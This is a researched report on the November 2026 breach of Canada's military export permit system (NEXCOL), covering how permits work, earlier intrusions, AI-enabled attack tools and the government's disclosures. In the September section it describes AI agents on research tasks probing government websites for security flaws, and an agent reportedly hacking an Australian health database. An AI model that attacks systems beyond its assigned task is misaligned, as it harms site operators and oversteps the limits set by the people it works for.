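# The breach of Canada's export permit system for military goods, November and December 2026

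## The permit system and the information it holds

In November 2026 intruders broke into New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the website through which companies apply to the Canadian government for permits to export weapons, military parts and other sensitive goods. Officials found the breach on 25 November while investigating several weeks of unauthorized activity on federal networks, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. The government disclosed the breach on 30 November. On 1 December it confirmed that data had been stolen, and the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the breach affected 4,600 people and organizations and 125,000 documents, according to The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026).

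Four federal bodies are involved in the case. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, issues export permits and runs NEXCOL. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of CSE, defends federal networks and issues public warnings. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, at the Treasury Board, oversees information technology across the federal government.

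### Why military goods need a permit

The Export and Import Permits Act prohibits exporting an item on the Export Control List without a permit. The permit names the item, the quantity, the recipient and the country, and the exporter must comply with those terms. Global Affairs Canada's *Export and brokering controls handbook* (2019) is the standard official guide to the process.

The list has eight groups in force. Group 2 covers goods and technology designed or modified for military use, from ammunition and vehicle parts to software. Group 9 separately lists complete weapon systems covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The other groups cover "dual-use" goods (civilian products with a possible military use), nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items, and a miscellaneous class. Most entries come from agreements among exporting countries, chiefly the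 Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Canada also adds its own entries, including recent ones for quantum computers, advanced chipmaking and certain metal 3D printers, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The latest edition of the guide to the list took effect on 1 May 2026, according to a schedule relayed by the customs brokers' society CSCB.

The permit system also covers technical knowledge. A company may need a permit to e-mail a drawing abroad, train a foreign technician or discuss a controlled design by telephone. According to Gowling WLG, under guidance that Global Affairs Canada issued in late 2025, even storing technology in the cloud requires a permit if there is more than a remote possibility that someone outside Canada could examine it in usable form. Permit applications contain the same sort of technical material.

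The Minister of Foreign Affairs decides applications, and officials can refuse them on the minister's policy direction. For military goods, the minister must consider whether the export would undermine peace and security, and whether the goods could help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism, organized crime, or serious violence against women and children. If a substantial risk of any of these remains after safeguards, the minister must refuse the application. The Act does not define "substantial risk", but Global Affairs Canada interprets it in its *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* for 2025 as a direct and foreseeable risk from the specific item. Fewer than 1 per cent of cases a year end in refusal.

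To apply such a test, officials need to know what the item can do, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, which is why applications are so detailed.

### An application, from account to decision

The handbook dates from the time of EXCOL, NEXCOL's predecessor, but it still governs what applicants write. Global Affairs Canada's *WalkMe content guide for New EXCOL* (2022), the user guide to the present site, refers applicants to the matching handbook section for many fields.

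To open an account, the normal first step, a company submits enrolment forms, and its users then receive an emailed link to create an access key, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Export Controls Online (NEXCOL)* page. The department says there that the connection from the user's computer to its server is encrypted, which protects data only in transit. Global Affairs Canada's *New Export Controls Online System (New EXCOL)* page lists services for account holders, including copying data from earlier permits, tracking applications and managing a stored set of consignees, the foreign parties who import the goods. Applicants can also file without an account, but with fewer functions.

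The form for military goods other than firearms has eight tabs.

On the first, "General", the applicant marks the export as permanent or temporary and describes the goods and their end use in plain language. A comments box, visible only to permit officers, is for details such as the shipping date, each party's contractual role and the reason for an urgent request. The handbook also lists warning signs about foreign customers, such as offering cash or refusing the usual training. Exporters should describe any suspicions in the application, so some files may contain a company's frank opinion of its customer.

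The "Applicant" and "Exporter" tabs contain the names, contact details, and tax and permit account numbers of those on the Canadian side, and the address from which the goods will leave. The applicant must be a resident of Canada.

In the "Consignee" tab, the applicant identifies the foreign recipient and gives its full street address, telephone numbers, e-mail and website. If the consignee will not use the goods itself, the applicant must also name the end user. For example, if a British firm buys Canadian parachutes and resells them to the Ministry of Defence, the firm is only the consignee and the ministry is the end user. If the firm builds the parachutes into its own ejector seats, it is the end user, and the applicant should explain where the seats go next.

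Under "Items", the applicant lists each product on its own line, with its name, its model or part number, and what it is for or part of. The applicant also enters the quantity and the price, which should be what the foreign customer actually pays, in Canadian dollars. Other fields cover the share of American content, the country of manufacture, whether the item was designed for military, space or nuclear use, whether it uses encryption, and its number on the Export Control List.

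The most revealing material is probably under "Documents". The handbook requires at least two attachments. One is a technical description detailed enough for officials to classify the item, which can include drawings, data sheets, manuals, component lists or exploded views. The other is an end-use assurance, either a certificate from the destination government or, failing that, a signed statement on the consignee's letterhead. The statement should give the items and quantities, the end user, the delivery location, every intermediary, the purpose and whether the goods will be resold. Global Affairs Canada also encourages applicants to attach the sales contract, the invoice and a letter of credit or similar document that identifies the banks on both sides. These extras are optional, so the amount of detail in a file depends partly on how much the applicant chose to add.

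The trade newsletter WTTL reported that the amended Export Permits Regulations now list all the information that applicants must provide, in line with existing NEXCOL practice.

The last two tabs cover delivery of the permit and the applicant's confirmation. After submission, a permit officer takes over the application. Officials check the classification, the parties and the risk of diversion, and they may consult the Department of National Defence, Canadian missions abroad and other agencies. The target processing time for a complete application is 10 working days, or 40 if officials need to consult outside the export controls bureau. The department can issue the permit, refuse it, or return an incomplete application without action.

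A permit file grows after approval, because permits for Group 2 goods usually allow several shipments and the exporter must report each quarter what it sent. Standard permits last up to two years, or up to five with proof of a long-term contract. The handbook sets a minimum retention period of two years after the last administrative use of the information. Under these rules, the records should go back several years.

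The NEXCOL user guide describes nine kinds of application, including two for timber logs, requests for advisory opinions on whether an item is controlled, permits for brokering deals between two foreign countries, and firearms permits, for which private individuals can apply. Documents from NEXCOL can therefore concern goods other than weapons and name people who work outside the defence industry.

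### What one file reveals

The following application and the companies in it are invented. A Canadian manufacturer, Northlake Optics, wants to sell thermal gunsights for armoured vehicles to a Polish distributor, Wisent Supply, which will resell them to the Polish defence ministry.

| Part of the application | Entry |
|---|---|
| General | Permanent export. Sights for the refit of one brigade's vehicles. Urgent, because the brigade starts training in April |
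| Applicant and exporter | Northlake Optics, plant address, name and direct line of the export manager |
| Consignee | Wisent Supply, Warsaw office, name and e-mail of its director |
| End user | Polish Ministry of National Defence, for delivery to a named depot |
| Item 1 | 40 thermal sights, model NL-40, at $62,000 each: $2,480,000 |
| Item 2 | 8 spare detectors at $18,500 each: $148,000 |
| Item 3 | 4 sights to return to the customer after warranty repair, no charge |
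| Classification | Group 2, designed for military use, made in Canada, 30 per cent American content |
| Documents | Data sheet with detection ranges, exploded drawing, signed end-use statement, sales contract, American re-export authorization for the detector |

This file shows that one brigade is refitting about 40 vehicles, when it needs them, and which depot will receive the equipment. The data sheet gives the distance at which the crews will be able to detect a target. A rival manufacturer would find the unit price, and perhaps the discount and payment terms in the contract. The file includes item 3 because the handbook advises exporters to add lines for expected repairs, estimated from past sales, so that they do not have to apply again. The item shows that Northlake expects one sight in ten to come back under warranty.

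Few of these facts would be secret on their own. A ministry might announce the refit, and a brochure might show the sight. The file combines them with names, signatures and direct telephone numbers, which would give a stranger enough detail to write a convincing e-mail to Wisent's director about a problem with the permit. The quarterly reports would later show how many sights had shipped.

An application may cover anything from a single hunting rifle to a fleet of vehicles. Companies with an established export record can also obtain multi-destination permits, whose applications do not specify consignees.

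### The scale in 2025

ThreatRoundup gives 5,724 export permit applications for 2025 and credits Global Affairs Canada's annual report. The figure matches the department's published total, although the rows for the separate groups add up to 5,725. The total covers every group on the list that the report tracks, including dual-use and nuclear goods. Military goods accounted for 3,502 applications, or about 61 per cent, with 3,492 in Group 2 and 10 in Group 9.

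By the end of the year, the department had issued permits for 4,663 of the 5,724 applications and refused 11. It returned 377 as incomplete or inconsistent. Another 411 were withdrawn, 237 because the export needed no individual permit and 174 at the applicant's request. Most of the rest were still under review. The number of applications processed annually rose from 4,298 in 2021 to 5,660 in 2025, and totalled about 24,000 over the five years.

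Military exports to countries other than the United States came to $2.045 billion in 2025, down from $2.504 billion the year before. Ground vehicles and their parts were the largest category, at about $930 million. Saudi Arabia remained the biggest customer by value, although its purchases fell from $1.3 billion to about $404 million.

| Destination | Military exports, 2025 (millions of Canadian dollars) | Permits used |
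|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 403.9 | 23 |
| Germany | 371.7 | 345 |
| Poland | 216.8 | 74 |
| Ukraine | 129.9 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 113.3 | 413 |
| Netherlands | 100.5 | 98 |

Because the breach involved documents, the right-hand column is a better guide than the dollar figures. Exporters used 18 times as many permits for Britain as for Saudi Arabia, although sales to Britain were worth little more than a quarter as much. If the number of documents rises with the number of permits, NEXCOL holds far more files on European buyers than the dollar figures suggest, and a single Saudi or Ukrainian file may describe a very large deal.

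The annual report gives only totals of this kind. Global Affairs Canada withholds the names of exporting companies, the values of individual contracts and the details of specific technologies because they are commercially confidential. Applicants enter this information in NEXCOL.

Two changes in 2025 expanded what companies file electronically. Exporters can now upload a single document that reports many shipments. The department also fully digitized voluntary disclosures, in which a company admits breaking the export rules. Both changes reduce paperwork, as the department said, but they also move shipment histories and admissions of fault into electronic files.

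### Exports to the United States

Most military exports to the United States still need no permit. Global Affairs Canada restated the exemption in its report on 2025 and attributed it to long-standing military cooperation, including a 1956 defence production agreement. A Canadian firm that supplies parts to an American aircraft maker may never have to apply for a permit for those sales.

The Group 2 goods that need a permit even for export to the United States are prohibited firearms such as automatic weapons, ammunition for police or military use, and bombs, rockets, missiles and similar munitions. Exporters used 138 permits for these goods in 2025, worth $142 million, more than half of it ammunition. Complete weapon systems in Group 9 also need authorization, but a general permit covers them, so the exporter notifies the department and reports twice a year instead of applying for each sale.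 Canada exported twelve military aircraft and three armoured combat vehicles to the United States in 2025. Outside the military groups, nuclear goods and some missile, chemical and biological items also need permits for export to the United States.

NEXCOL should therefore hold little about most American customers of Canada's defence industry. It should hold information about American suppliers, however, because a Canadian company exporting goods that contain military technology controlled by the United States must attach proof of American approval. According to Global Affairs Canada's handbook, that proof can be an export licence, a re-export authorization, or an agreement under which an American firm shares technical help or manufacturing rights. The Northlake file, for example, contains the American authorization for the detector as well as the Polish sales contract, although the sale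 has no American buyer.

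## Earlier intrusions and warnings before November 2026

Global Affairs Canada had suffered at least two intrusions before hackers broke into NEXCOL. It discovered one in January 2022 and confirmed the other in January 2024. From late 2024, the Cyber Centre warned that AI was making attacks faster and easier. In November 2026, an intruder took customer data from the telecommunications company Bell Canada. No source links any of these events to the NEXCOL breach.

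### Two intrusions at Global Affairs Canada

The Treasury Board Secretariat said officials detected the first attack on 19 January 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian government investigating another hack at Global Affairs* (2024). The article does not report what the intruders reached or how long they had been inside. David Shipley, head of the New Brunswick firm Beauceron Security, recalled two years later that Global Affairs had recovered fairly quickly.

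The department investigated after the attack. It concluded that it was "very likely" to face another online threat and that the impact would be "very high", according to The Hill Times, as cited by Tech Newsday. A second breach occurred within two years.

Global Affairs Canada confirmed that breach on 30 January 2024. It said someone had gained unauthorized access to the personal information of users, including employees, according to Reuters' *Canada's foreign affairs department hit by data breach*. CBC News reported a wider intrusion that affected at least two internal hard drives and many staff members' emails, calendars and contacts. The department declined to give details, citing operational and security reasons.

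An internal email seen by CBC News is the best clue to how long the second intrusion lasted. According to the email, data was at risk for anyone who had connected remotely through the department's virtual private network between 30 December 2023 and 24 January 2024. That 26-day period covers only the risk to remote workers, and the intruders may have had access for longer.

On 24 January the department cut remote access to its network within Canada. Employees in government buildings could still work normally, and the department gave remote staff workarounds. It reported the incident to the Privacy Commissioner and worked to restore remote access with the Cyber Centre and Shared Services Canada, which runs common computer services for federal departments.

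Shipley asked whether the department had fully removed the first intruders in 2022. Tech Newsday reports no evidence that they had stayed, or that the same people were behind both attacks. Shipley also urged the government to explain the breach publicly so that other organizations could learn from it.

The second intrusion involved the network that officials use for their work, whereas exporters reach NEXCOL through the web. Tech Newsday does not mention permit files. The case is therefore little evidence about the security of NEXCOL itself, but it gave the department good reason to expect attackers to return.

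### Early warnings about AI

On 30 October 2024 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) released its National Cyber Threat Assessment for 2025-2026, the latest edition of its main public forecast. The Centre expected both state-sponsored and financially motivated attacks to affect Canadians more often, and judged that AI was "almost certainly" making it easier to become an attacker and improving the quality, scale and precision of attacks. It repeated that judgement about AI in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), an advisory issued days before officials discovered the NEXCOL breach.

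Attacks on federal institutions were already routine. The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*. Of these, 1,528 were at federal institutions, or about four a day. The Cyber Centre detected 1,094 of the federal incidents itself, and the institutions reported the other 434. These figures don't measure how serious the incidents were.

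The response sometimes went beyond defence. In 2025 the Cyber Centre found a phishing campaign (messages meant to trick the recipient) aimed at federal institutions. CSE's foreign intelligence staff identified the attackers' tools, and CSE then disrupted the computers the attackers were using.

In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said in a statement on the most advanced AI models that attackers were already using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, imitate people's voices and faces, and find several weaknesses and combine them into one attack. It said AI was also helping less skilled people carry out more sophisticated attacks. In early or mid-September, the agency warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. That campaign affected factories, energy and water systems, chemical plants, food producers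 and commercial buildings.

### The statement of 29 September

Later that month, questions arose about whether AI agents had attacked the government's own websites. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one.

On 29 September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security acknowledged reports of suspicious activity, including suspected AI agent activity, against publicly accessible government websites (*Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites*, 2026). It said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time" and that public websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests, which do not in themselves indicate a successful attack. The Cyber Centre was still assessing the information with other parts of the government.

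Officials did not identify the reports, but the timing suggests they came from Transluce, a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity. *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Transluce told the Canadian government about its findings on Monday 28 September, the Cyber Centre responded on Tuesday, and Transluce published on Wednesday. *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Riehl, 2026) also treats the statement as a response to Transluce. Officials may also have meant other reports, since Transluce had already published findings on similar activity elsewhere.

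The Transluce report is the work of Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They found the Canadian activity in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive with a feature that fetches web pages on request. Agents had apparently used the feature to send queries to other sites. On 28 May and 9 June 2026 the archive captured 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, the national library and archive. The requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911. (Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) gives the first date as 8 May, but Transluce's own report has 28 May.)

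Most of the requests were ordinary searches, but thirteen, or about 1.4 per cent, probed the site for security flaws. Cable and colleagues call these attempts rudimentary and say they apparently failed.

A similar American case suggests why an agent might try to break into an archive of century-old divorce records. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to get around the site's filters. The figures they sought matched a question in a Google test of AI web research. Cable and colleagues infer that nobody had given the agents a hacking task and that they were graded only on finding obscure facts. The tactics used in the Canadian attempts resembled activity from the same period that Cable and colleagues attribute to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but they do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to the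 company's agents.

These attempts had little in common with the theft of confidential permit files, because the agents wanted public information. Cable and colleagues found no case in which agents obtained anything else. The statement of 29 September is consistent with the later disclosure of the NEXCOL breach, because officials limited their assurance to what they knew at the time.

The episode is more useful for showing how the government learned of the activity. Transluce reported it four months after the first requests, and officials did not say in their statement whether federal monitoring had already detected it. Officials also had a recent example of a more serious outcome, since Australia had disclosed a week earlier that an OpenAI agent had hacked into its national healthcare database, according to Riehl.

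### October: website shutdowns and a new attack framework

On 21 October 2026 the government took some of its websites offline. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it did this to protect government systems and Canadians' information, following guidance from the Cyber Centre (Morrison 2026, *Some government websites taken down in response to security risk*). The danger came from vulnerabilities newly discovered with the help of AI in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of the world's websites depend on. Governments and companies worked through the night to install updates, and some federal sites were still down the next day (Morrison 2026, *Some government websites still down in response to security risk*).

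This was a precaution against a worldwide flaw, and it showed that Ottawa was willing to interrupt public services to gain time for repairs. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, an undated guide from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, advises organizations to assume that attackers using AI may exploit flaws much faster than software makers can publish fixes, and faster than users can install them.

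On 25 October the agency followed with a warning about Storm-0940, a group that had used an AI framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organizations. The group is the main example in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), which concerns "agentic" AI, which can link separate stages of an attack and carry them out with less human direction. In some cases the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours.

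The Cyber Centre stressed that none of the techniques was new. The group relied on familiar weaknesses such as poorly protected accounts and unpatched software. The new development was that one framework could connect the steps and repeat them against many targets. The agency considered this more important than the group's identity because other attackers could use a similar framework.

The agency also said that much of the activity was still "noisy" enough for skilled defenders to detect, but it expected the activity to become more targeted and harder to see. Its advice was mostly conventional: stronger login checks, prompt updates, limited access for each user and good security logs. It also advised organizations to decide in advance who has the authority to disconnect a system, and to practise for incidents that unfold within hours.

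### The advisory of 20 November

The Cyber Centre's separate advisory on AI-enabled attack tools is dated 21 November, but the agency first issued it at 10:14 p.m. Ottawa time on 20 November. Officials discovered the NEXCOL breach five days later.

The advisory covers offensive security tools, which are programs that imitate or carry out attacks. Companies use them to test their own defences, but criminals and spies can also use them to break in. The Cyber Centre was tracking a growing number of tools that use AI to automate or speed up parts of an intrusion that once needed more direct human work. When the government disclosed the November intrusion, it said the hackers appeared to be using "AI-enabled tools", according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). By the advisory's definition, that phrase could cover anything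 from one automated step to most of an operation.

The Cyber Centre estimated how common each tool was from the infrastructure that it had identified worldwide.

| Tool | Share of observed infrastructure |
|---|---|
| ARTEX | 46 per cent |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 per cent |
| PentAGI | 14 per cent |
| Several others | the remaining 12 per cent or so |

These figures are shares of infrastructure, not of attacks, and they are not specific to Canada. If the infrastructure consisted of 1,000 servers, about 460 would have been running ARTEX, but one of those might have attacked hundreds of organizations and another none. The percentages also leave out any infrastructure that the Cyber Centre did not find, so the best-hidden users may be missing.

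The advisory's most direct warning for Canada was that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organizations in several sectors for several months, and still were. The Cyber Centre did not attribute this activity to anyone, and it cautioned that targeting "is not an indication of compromise". For example, a server that tries and fails to log in to a company's network has targeted the company without compromising it. The agency said it notifies Canadian organizations when it learns of activity against them.

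The agency advised Canadian organizations with applications, databases or cloud services on the internet to assume that the activity could affect them. NEXCOL is one such application, but the warning was general and is not evidence that anyone in the government knew of a specific threat to the permit system.

The Cyber Centre said AI tools could do in minutes some work that once took attackers days or weeks, such as finding and exploiting a weak point. This speed gives defenders less time to stop an attack. But attacks were "not yet fully autonomous". People still chose the targets, set the objectives and oversaw the operation, while the tools did more of the work in between. The agency had made the same judgement in its October bulletin.

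The developer of ARTEX stopped publishing its source code on 8 October, but others had already copied the project more than 12,000 times. The Cyber Centre told organizations to expect the tool to stay in circulation.

#### Links to China

In the advisory, the Cyber Centre repeated Microsoft's description of Storm-0940 as a Chinese actor. It treated the attacks on Canadian organizations from ARTEX servers separately, and noted that other publicly reported uses of ARTEX remained unattributed.

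The agency judged that Chinese cyber actors "almost certainly" posed the greatest continuing espionage threat to Canada. It based this on a wider record that included their use of hijacked computers, automated scanning and manual operations, and said those activities were distinct from the AI-enabled tools in the advisory. Because so many copies of ARTEX were in circulation, finding the tool in an attack would be weak evidence of Chinese involvement.

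### The Bell Canada breach

By 22 November, Bell had disclosed that data belonging to enterprise customers was stolen in a breach on 17 November, according to NetNewsLedger's *Bell says attacker stole enterprise customer data from its systems* (2026). On the morning of 23 November, the company emailed its customers about an intrusion that also occurred on 17 November. An unknown party had entered an internal system containing personal information, according to The Canadian Press' *Bell investigating agentic cyberattack that exposed customer information last week* (2026). Bell said that two "separate and unrelated" incidents had occurred in the week of 17 November, one of which affected residential and business customers. The other may have been the theft from enterprise customers.

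The intrusion described in the email affected customers of Bell and the related brands Bell Aliant, Bell MTS, Virgin Plus and Lucky Mobile. The data may have included names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers, account numbers, product information, and the date and amount of each customer's last payment. Bell spokesperson Ellen Murphy said the intruder had not accessed credit card or banking information and that services had continued normally. Bell told customers to be wary of unsolicited requests from anyone claiming to represent the company, since such details can make these requests more convincing.

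Murphy blamed an "agentic threat actor", which suggests that AI agents carried out at least part of the attack. It is unclear from the phrase alone how much they did or who directed them. Riehl (2026), in *Telecom giant Bell says “agentic threat actor” accessed customer information*, lists other recent breaches at the accounting firm KPMG in Canada, a British Columbia school district and the retailer Staples Canada. Riehl notes that AI use had not been confirmed in every case.

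Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026) later cited both the Bell and NEXCOL breaches as examples of a growing threat, but did not claim they were connected. Xinhua says Bell confirmed its breach on 17 November, but other reports say the intrusion happened that day.

Bell asked the cybercrime unit of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to investigate. It also gave the Cyber Centre and its enterprise customers technical traces of the attack so that other organizations could search their systems for them. The Canadian Press reported this on 23 November, two days before officials found the breach of NEXCOL.

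## Discovery, shutdown and first disclosure, 25 to 30 November 2026

Global Affairs Canada learned of the NEXCOL breach on Wednesday 25 November, after the government detected unauthorized activity on its networks. The public heard about both on the evening of Monday 30 November. Almost everything known about the days in between comes from two short statements released that evening: the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) and Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026).

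| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| The "past several weeks", as of 30 November | The government detects unauthorized activity within its networks |
| Wednesday 25 November | Global Affairs Canada becomes aware of the NEXCOL breach |
| Start not disclosed | NEXCOL goes offline while staff add protective measures and test the system |
| Saturday 28 November | The department finishes restoring NEXCOL |
| Monday 30 November, earlier in the day | Anita Anand, the foreign minister, directs officials to contact "the impacted users" |
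| Monday 30 November, about 8:50 p.m. | The Office of the Chief Information Officer discloses the wider activity |
| Shortly afterwards | Anand discloses the NEXCOL breach |

The time given, 8:50 p.m. in Ottawa, comes from the transmission stamp on a newswire copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat text. Riehl (2026) reports in *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says* that Anand's statement followed shortly after.

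Anand did not say when NEXCOL went offline. If the department disconnected it only after discovering the breach, the outage lasted less than four days and covered at most three working days. The department received roughly 23 applications per working day in 2025, so an outage of three working days might have delayed about 70.

She also did not explain how officials found the breach, saying only that they uncovered it "following" the detection of the wider activity. An automatic alert, a search through old logs or a tip from another agency would all fit that description.

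### The unknown date of entry

The department became aware of the breach on 25 November. Nobody has said publicly when the intruders got in. Xinhua reported that the breach "occurred on Nov. 25", confusing the date of discovery with the date of the intrusion. The Associated Press correctly reported that the ministry discovered the breach that day (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*).

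The difference affects what the intruders could have seen. They had 24 days before the discovery if they entered on 1 November, but only one if they entered on 24 November. A company that filed an application on 20 November would want to know whether the intruders still had access then.

The intruders had entered NEXCOL by 25 November, but it is unclear when they first got in. The Office of the Chief Information Officer mentioned the "past several weeks", but that phrase describes when the government detected activity across its networks. The intruders may have reached NEXCOL before the first detection or near the end of that period. After the intrusion of January 2024, an internal email told staff the dates between which their data was at risk, but officials had published no such dates for NEXCOL by the end of 30 November.

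### The Chief Information Officer's statement

The Office of the Chief Information Officer speaks for the whole government during a cyberattack, while each department is responsible for its own systems. This is probably why there were two statements and why the first did not mention NEXCOL.

In November, the office said that the government had detected "unauthorized activity within its networks". This went further than the Cyber Centre's assurance of 29 September, which concerned suspicious requests to public websites and in which the Centre reported no sign of a compromise.

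The office was less certain about the cause, saying the activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". The word "appears" qualifies both the involvement of malicious actors and their use of AI, and the office offered no evidence for either. It cited the Cyber Centre's recent advisory, which describes how attackers in general use AI but contains nothing about this intrusion.

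The office also said that other organizations in Canada and abroad had detected "similar incidents". It did not name the organizations or explain how the incidents were similar. They could have involved the same tool, the same software flaw or only the same general kind of attack. Britain had just blamed AI tools for an attack on its welfare and pensions department, and the European Commission was recovering from an AI-assisted attack first detected on 22 October. Gillies points out that Canada did not link its own case to either attack.

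The office promised that if the government found that personal or company information had been affected, the responsible department would notify those concerned as quickly as possible. It ended by saying that federal defence tools are "designed to detect and block malicious activity", which describes their purpose, not how well they worked in this case.

### The minister's statement

Anand was more specific, naming the system, giving the dates of discovery and restoration, and calling the event a breach without qualification. She used almost the same sentence about AI-enabled tools, but applied it to the activity on government networks that led officials to the breach. She did not explicitly say that such tools were used against NEXCOL itself, although most readers would reasonably think she meant that.

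| Question | Office of the Chief Information Officer | Anand |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruders reach? | Federal networks, with no system named | NEXCOL |
| When did they enter? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How did they get in? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who were they? | "Malicious cyber threat actors", hedged with "appears" | The same, about the wider activity |
| Did data leave? | Not stated | Not stated |
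| Whom will officials contact? | Anyone whose information they find was affected | "The impacted users" |
| Which services are affected? | Some public sites may go offline | NEXCOL was offline and is back |

The row on contacting people gives the best hint of what the department already knew. The Office of the Chief Information Officer wrote of notifying people if the government found their information had been affected, whereas Anand said she had already, "earlier today", directed officials to contact the impacted users. The department must therefore have had some idea by Monday of whom to contact. But "impacted" could mean users whose files the intruders had copied, users whose accounts they had entered, or users who had lost access during the outage.

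The minister gave this order five days after the discovery and two days after exporters could use NEXCOL again. She did not explain the timing or say whether officials had already contacted anyone. The department may have wanted to find out whose information was involved before contacting people. A general warning to every account holder on the first day would have told them less, but they could have started watching for suspicious emails about their permits sooner.

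### Why a government takes its own sites offline

The Office of the Chief Information Officer warned that the government might temporarily take some public web pages and services offline "as a precaution while security patches are applied". A patch is a software change that fixes a flaw. Staff may need hours or days to obtain it, test that it does not break the service, and install it on every affected server. Until then, the site is exposed to any attackers who know about the flaw and can reach the site over the internet. Taking the site offline blocks their access, but also blocks everyone else's.

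Shutting down services is easier to justify when attacks move quickly. Asked about the suspended services on 1 December, Prime Minister Mark Carney said they were suspended "because the speed with which you have to act is much faster" than before (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*). Staff can often patch a running site in time if attackers need a week to exploit a new flaw, but if attackers need only an hour, staff may have to choose between taking the site down and risking a breach.

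The government had also taken websites offline on 21 October because of flaws in PHP. Beauchemin (2026) reports in *Canadian apps and government websites go offline to ward off online danger* that websites in several countries went offline that day, and that security experts called it one of the largest online vulnerability problems they had ever had to fix. Morrison reported that the Office of the Chief Information Officer said then that some sites might be unavailable during the updates and that staff were working to restore access "as quickly and securely as possible". The office's November warning was much the same, but by then the government had also found intruders.

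An offline government site is therefore not in itself evidence of a breach. In October the government was acting on a known flaw. With NEXCOL it was responding to a known breach, where disconnecting the system can also cut off an intruder and stop further copying. The Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal falls between the two. Officials took it offline because of suspicious online activity, and the Cyber Centre later said that no data was lost, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026).

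The European Commission had also temporarily shut down several applications, and the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which tracks money laundering, took some systems offline after someone gained unauthorized access to a limited number of them, according to *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026).

It is unclear how many Canadian sites went offline because of the November activity. Caruso-Moro and Niari write that the federal statement said staff had taken some public pages and services offline, whereas the Office of the Chief Information Officer had said only that the government "may" do so. On the evening of 30 November, NEXCOL was the only system that either statement named as having been offline.

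### What the restoration shows

Anand said that staff had put protective measures in place and completed testing before all services were "safely restored" on 28 November. She did not describe the measures or the tests, but the department had presumably closed the route the intruders used, or at least made it harder to use, before reconnecting the system to the internet.

The quick return is weaker evidence about the rest of the incident. A patch closes a hole, but it does not retrieve documents that an intruder has already copied, and it may not remove an intruder who has stolen a valid password or installed a hidden way back in. To rule those out, staff have to reset accounts, inspect the servers and go through the logs. They may have done all of this by Saturday, since three days could be enough for a single web application if the cause was simple. Or they may have restored NEXCOL on a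 clean server and left much of the investigation for later.

The minister said that officials had "taken steps to contain and mitigate the incident" and were continuing to investigate, which suggests that work remained. Early reports disagreed about whether this meant the breach had been contained. ThreatRoundup wrote that the department kept NEXCOL offline while it contained the breach, as if containment was finished, whereas Markovic described officials as still working to contain it. The minister's statement doesn't fully support either version, because officials could have taken steps to contain the breach without having contained it.

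Even if NEXCOL was fully secure, the intruders could still have been in other federal networks. Two days after the restoration, the Office of the Chief Information Officer was still investigating the wider activity and warning of more shutdowns.

For comparison, the European Commission had restored most of its affected applications by 19 November, four weeks after it first detected its attack, according to Gillies. The Commission had several applications to repair, so the difference in timing does not show that Canada handled its breach better or rushed.

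### The first reports

The earliest coverage did not mention the export permit system. A Reuters story appeared on BNN Bloomberg's website at 9:30 p.m. on 30 November. Even after an update at 9:51 p.m., it covered only the Office of the Chief Information Officer's vague statement about an intrusion into federal networks. It put the news in the context of "Black October", security specialists' name for a month of major breaches worldwide attributed to AI tools, including the theft of US$6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

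The Associated Press had combined the two statements in a report by 11:39 p.m. Its reporter, Gillies, wrote that NEXCOL had been breached and that the government had not identified the attackers or said whether they had accessed or stolen any information.

On 1 December the security news site The Hacker News published *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack*. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the article reported that Ottawa had not said whether any data was taken or who was responsible. The word "suspected" in the headline expressed caution about the use of AI, as the government's "appears" had. The headline did not mention that the system, NEXCOL, also handles civilian goods.

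ThreatRoundup listed its own open questions: what the intruders had accessed or stolen, which other systems they had reached, who they were, and what evidence pointed to AI. It noted that neither statement explained the AI claim. For a first-day summary, this was a good account of how little the government had disclosed.

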